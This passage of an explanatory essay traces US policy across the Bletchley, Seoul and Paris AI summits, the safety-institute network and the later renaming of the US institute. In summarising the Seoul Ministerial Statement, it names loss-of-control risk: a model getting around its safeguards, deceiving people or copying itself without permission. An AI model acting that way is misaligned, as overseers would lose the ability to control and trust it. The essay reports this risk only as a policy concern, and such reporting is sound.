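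Robert Trager of Oxford was more hopeful. He pointed to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union joined while they were enemies. The treaty shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger, but unlike the Declaration, it imposed binding obligations. Drexel added that American diplomats often complained that China made cooperation on shared problems depend on the wider rivalry. Michael Kratsios, formerly Donald Trump's chief technology officer, told the Washington Post that he was "extremely disappointed" that China was there at all.

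China's endorsement of the declaration was a modest gain for the United States, which now shared a vocabulary for frontier risk with its main competitor. All the countries present, including China, also agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States gave up nothing in return and kept its chip restrictions.

### Harris's day at the summit

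Harris reached Bletchley shortly before noon on 2 November, the last leader to arrive. Green (2023) recorded in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* that Harris told a reporter she thought the summit would make a difference, and that she did not answer when asked whether AI would "exterminate us". She sat to Sunak's right for a session with other leaders, then joined a second with company executives and civil society representatives.

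Both discussions were private, but a White House official told reporters beforehand what Harris would argue. In the leaders' session she was to press for managing the full spectrum of AI risks, which the official described as "threats to individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". This summary did not mention threats to humanity as a whole, which Harris had put at one end of that spectrum the day before. She would ask other leaders for coordinated action in three areas: labelling genuine government content so that people could tell it from fakes, stopping lenders, landlords and medical professionals from using discriminatory algorithms, and building institutes like the new American one.

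In the second session she was to tell companies to put customers, communities and democracies ahead of profit. She would also argue that nobody should discuss the future of AI without workers, rights advocates, researchers and the people it affects.

Afterwards Harris told reporters that part of the American role had been "to require" that the meetings take some account of "the full spectrum of risks", although the United States was a guest and the meeting was not binding. When a reporter asked whether the other leaders were now leaning her way, Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, replied that the American voice had been "significant" and moved on to civil society without naming a leader who had changed position. She was more specific about disinformation, saying that most of the leaders she had spoken to considered it one of their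 biggest concerns.

Other accounts support Harris's description of the mood of the meeting, but not her account of who caused it. Alexandra Reeve Givens told the Washington Post on the first day that officials on one of her panels had talked about misinformation and automated systems in criminal justice. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risk. But several people were already saying this independently of Harris. That first morning, before her speech, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had put bias, disinformation and deepfakes in the first of his "buckets" of risk. Nick Clegg of Meta had warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges".

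Harris also said that the United States had made it a priority for civil society to have "an equal voice at the table". She had helped to get some groups invited, and they sat in the same room as the heads of government and the companies. But according to CSIS, most of the civil society organizations in town for the summit were not on the guest list and met at the British Library in London instead.

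### The statement on testing models

On 2 November, a smaller group of governments went further than the Declaration and backed a separate statement on testing frontier models. The group consisted of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Ten AI companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, also backed the statement. China did not back it, and Sunak called the group "like-minded governments".

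In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments accepted an "increasing role" in making sure people outside the companies evaluate frontier models before and after release. The tests were meant to cover dangers to national security and public safety, and "significant societal harms", a phrase that could include some of Harris's concerns. The governments also planned to build up their own testing staff, share results and work towards common standards.

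The governments qualified nearly all of these commitments. They would invest "depending on their circumstances", share results where they could do so safely, and agree on standards "in due course". The companies acknowledged their responsibility for safety, but none of them promised in the statement to hand over a particular model or to delay a release if a test went badly. The chair's summary made the outcome sound firmer, describing an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release. It also recorded separate commitments by companies to let Britain's institute test their models in advance.

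Some participants wanted more than voluntary testing. Several said that governments would eventually have to put the companies' promises into law, as Harris had argued in London. Another suggestion was to presume a model dangerous until its developer showed it was safe. British officials did not name the people who made these proposals, and left the proposals for the later summits.

The statement gave each government the main role for models "developed within their countries", under its own laws. This mattered most for the United States, because most of the models would come from companies there. Eight of the ten companies were American, and the other two were Mistral, which was French, and Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner. However, Britain had more advanced plans for testing than the United States, where Raimondo had announced an institute only the day before.

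## The Seoul summit and the network of AI safety institutes

Raimondo had promised at Bletchley that the new American institute would work with Britain's, and on 1 April 2024 she and Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding in Washington. The two institutes planned to run at least one joint test of a publicly available model and to look into exchanging staff. The memorandum was not a treaty and gave neither government any power over AI companies.

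At the signing, Raimondo borrowed Harris's phrase, saying the partnership would speed up both institutes' work "across the full spectrum", on risks to national security and to "broader society". She had not talked this way at Bletchley. But she still named no particular harm, and the institutes' first joint test of a new model covered only frontier risk. In November 2024 they published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards held up, but not whether it was biased.

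Raimondo also predicted that more such partnerships would create "a global network of AI safety". Seven weeks later, governments endorsed that idea in Seoul.

### An online session and a ministers' meeting

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May. The organizers billed it as a "mini summit", and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that attendance and news coverage were lower than at Bletchley. On the first evening, leaders met online for an hour and 42 minutes, according to *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the session.

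The Washington Times (2024) reports that Harris represented the United States, and a news photograph in BTA's *South Korea AI Summit* (2024) shows Yoon listening to her speech. She was far less visible than she had been in November. There seems to be no public transcript or official summary of the speech, so it is impossible to tell whether she repeated her London argument.

Other leaders took a broad view of risk that evening. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, listed disinformation, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *President Meloni’s video message to the AI Seoul Summit*, Meloni (2024) worried that AI would replace skilled workers, concentrate wealth and make the middle classes disappear.

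Ministers met in person the next day at a research institute in Seoul. The United States sent a delegation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, but public accounts do not seem to name its leader. The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes only countries and organizations. The best evidence of the American position at Seoul is therefore what Raimondo announced and what the government signed.

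The hosts had widened the agenda since Bletchley. Yoon wanted the summit to cover innovation and "inclusivity", meaning a fair share of AI's benefits for all countries and people, as well as safety. According to the UK government's programme, ministers would discuss safety testing and the risks of frontier models in their first session, and the damage AI might do to the environment, jobs, public information and fairness in their second. Harris had asked for roughly this balance in November, although the Korean hosts had their own reasons for wanting it. Critics complained that the new topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint because many other forums already discussed AI in general.

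### Raimondo's plan for the institute

On the opening day, Raimondo published a strategic vision for the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarizes it in two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science.

The first principle was a reply to people who thought safety work would hold the industry back. Raimondo put it more bluntly, saying that "safety fosters innovation". Her claim is plausible when customers avoid technology they do not trust, but less so when a company has to delay a profitable model to test it.

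The second principle explains what the institute was for. Nobody had standard measures for frontier AI, and methods for testing models were immature. A government that wanted to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon had no agreed way to find out. The institute therefore set itself three goals:

- to advance the science of AI safety
- to work out, demonstrate and spread good safety practices
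- to support institutions, communities and coordination around AI safety.

In practice, this meant testing advanced models, writing guidelines on evaluation and on reducing risk, and doing technical research.

The plan gave present harms a small place. In *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates industrial standards, wrote that the AI safety institute worked "across the spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. A wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition plainly falls under individual rights. But the department's summary of the vision mentions no project on policing, health insurance or hiring, and the tests it describes are of "advanced models and systems". In the administration's defence, the White House had issued rules on federal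 agencies' use of AI two months earlier, and those dealt with rights in detail, so the institute did not have to cover everything.

Raimondo also announced that the United States would help launch a global network of safety institutes. The network would build on the American institute's work with its counterparts in Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and with the European Union's AI Office. Its members would meet later that year near San Francisco, where the American institute had just opened an office and hoped to recruit.

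Her reasons were partly geopolitical. She wanted the "rules of the road on AI" to be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". At Bletchley she had called for every nation's help, but the network she described in May was for allies and like-minded partners.

Britain and the United States each presented the network as their own achievement. In the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, Donelan credited Britain with leading "the global movement on AI safety", while NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken* (2024) dates the launch to Raimondo's announcement. Both versions are defensible. Britain had the first institute and secured the leaders' agreement with South Korea, and Raimondo had described the network in April and offered to host its first meeting.

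### The three Seoul texts

Governments agreed on three non-binding documents, all reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent. The next day, ministers of 27 countries and the European Union adopted the much longer Seoul Ministerial Statement. The United States endorsed all three.

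The Seoul Declaration calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and gives none of them priority. It describes risk only in general terms. The leaders wanted to address "the broad range of risks from AI" and to protect democratic values, human rights and privacy, but they did not mention biological weapons or loss of control, nor did they mention biased algorithms or deepfakes. They referred to frontier AI once, to recognize the "particular responsibility" of the organizations that develop and deploy it. The Seoul Declaration is vaguer than the Bletchley Declaration about both kinds of risk.

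The Statement of Intent is narrower and more useful. It deals with the science of testing. The countries said their institutes might share information about what models can do and where they fail, exchange tests and data sets, set up common technical resources, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". They also wanted the institutes' methods to be compatible. Two institutes might test the same model for dangerous knowledge of chemistry but use different questions and scoring. If only one found a danger, nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the model or had just measured different things.

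The annex covers more than frontier risk. The countries referred to "commercially and publicly available AI systems", and institutes that monitor harms could record a wrongful arrest as well as a security breach. But no institute had to do any of this, because the steps "may include" the items on the list, several of them only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

Harris's phrase appears in the Ministerial Statement, where ministers began their section on safety by declaring it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". No public source credits the United States with proposing these words. They may have come from American officials, who had been using the phrase since November, but any of the other governments could have picked it up.

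The ministers also used the phrase differently from Harris. She defined the spectrum by who is harmed, from humanity as a whole to one man left without a health plan by a faulty insurance algorithm. The ministers defined it by technology, including risks from "current and frontier" AI systems and from systems that might be built in future. Their definition can include Harris's example, since the algorithm is a current system, but it does not draw attention to the person harmed.

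Ministers followed this with principles that could help him, such as explainability, privacy, accountability and human oversight. They encouraged everyone who develops or deploys AI to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy" its adverse effects. "Remedy" implies putting things right for people already harmed, but the ministers created no procedure for this. Most of the rest of the section is about frontier models.

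They described two severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorists, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without permission. The wording of this second risk, loss of control, is close to that of Biden's executive order and far more specific than the Bletchley Declaration's.

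| Harm | Harris in London | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Named | Named as risks in biotechnology | Named |
| Chemical weapons | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Named | Named as risks in cybersecurity | Not named |
| Loss of control | Not named | Named | Named, in detail |
| Bias or discrimination | Named | Named | Not named |
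| Deepfakes or deceptive content | Named | Named | Not named |
| Disinformation | Named | Named | Not named |

So the governments adopted Harris's phrase in a text that omits all the present harms she had used to explain it. Ministers found room in the text for low-power computer chips and copyright, and disinformation and bias were on their programme that same day, so neither lack of space nor forgetfulness explains the omission. They may have felt that the Bletchley Declaration, which they said they were building on, had already covered these harms. The omission of cyberattacks is harder to explain, because they had been central to the case for worrying about frontier AI.

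The most concrete plan was also about frontier risk. Ministers intended to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The Bletchley summit had produced no comparable task with a target date. The statement contains no such plan for harms to individuals, although ministers promised to support AI education and to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI.

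China did not sign any of the three texts. As at Bletchley, the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS. It took part, but was the only one of the 20 governments on the official list of participants that did not endorse the Ministerial Statement. Its reasons are not public. For the United States, this was a step back from November, when both countries had at least agreed on a description of the dangers.

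### Promises from sixteen companies

On the summit's first day, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. They also promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not control an extreme risk, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*.

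The promise to stop went beyond anything the White House had obtained from companies in 2023. Its value depends on the threshold at which a company would stop, which the companies decide for themselves, although they agreed to take advice from governments and safety institutes. Geoffrey Cain of the Tech Integrity Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Times that voluntary pledges "are not going to solve a problem as enormous as this one".

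Not every company that signed saw extreme risk as the main problem. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, told reporters that since Bletchley the industry had focused more on "the most pressing concerns", including disinformation, data security and bias. He wanted companies to put most of their effort into the risks most likely to cause problems, a view close to Harris's.

### San Francisco and Paris

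The Commerce and State departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier and promised to repeal Biden's executive order, so the American officials at the meeting could not be sure their institute would survive.

The members chose research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries as their priorities. They also announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, which people were using for fraud and to make sexual images of others without their consent. This came closer to Harris's example of the woman threatened with deepfakes than anything in the Seoul texts. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial test of Meta's Llama 3.1, a publicly available model, checking its general knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its performance in several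 languages. The main purpose was to learn how to run the same test in different countries.

The new administration changed the American approach to the summits within weeks of taking office and revoking the order. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, the United States declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which was endorsed by about 60 countries, including China. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

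The refusal was not simply a rejection of work on frontier risk. French officials had told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris, and the statement contained little on catastrophic risk. Britain, which had started the summits, also did not sign, complaining that the text was too vague on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The network continued after this change. In December 2025 its members, which still included the United States, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator.

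### The American institute after Biden

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor as Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems. His priorities did not include individual rights, so the institute continued testing for frontier risks but lost the limited scope Raimondo's plan had given it to address present harms.

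The body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report from November, says it is tiny and has no permanent leader. One director was hired in April and lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or suppressed findings, but others think it might bring the centre more influence and money.

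The government still wants to preview powerful new models before release, and Trump has asked companies to allow this, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not judge how demanding the tests were.

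On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

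At Bletchley, the United States had backed a larger role for governments in testing frontier models. Under the accord, companies hire the people who check their work. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will make sure the companies keep their promises.
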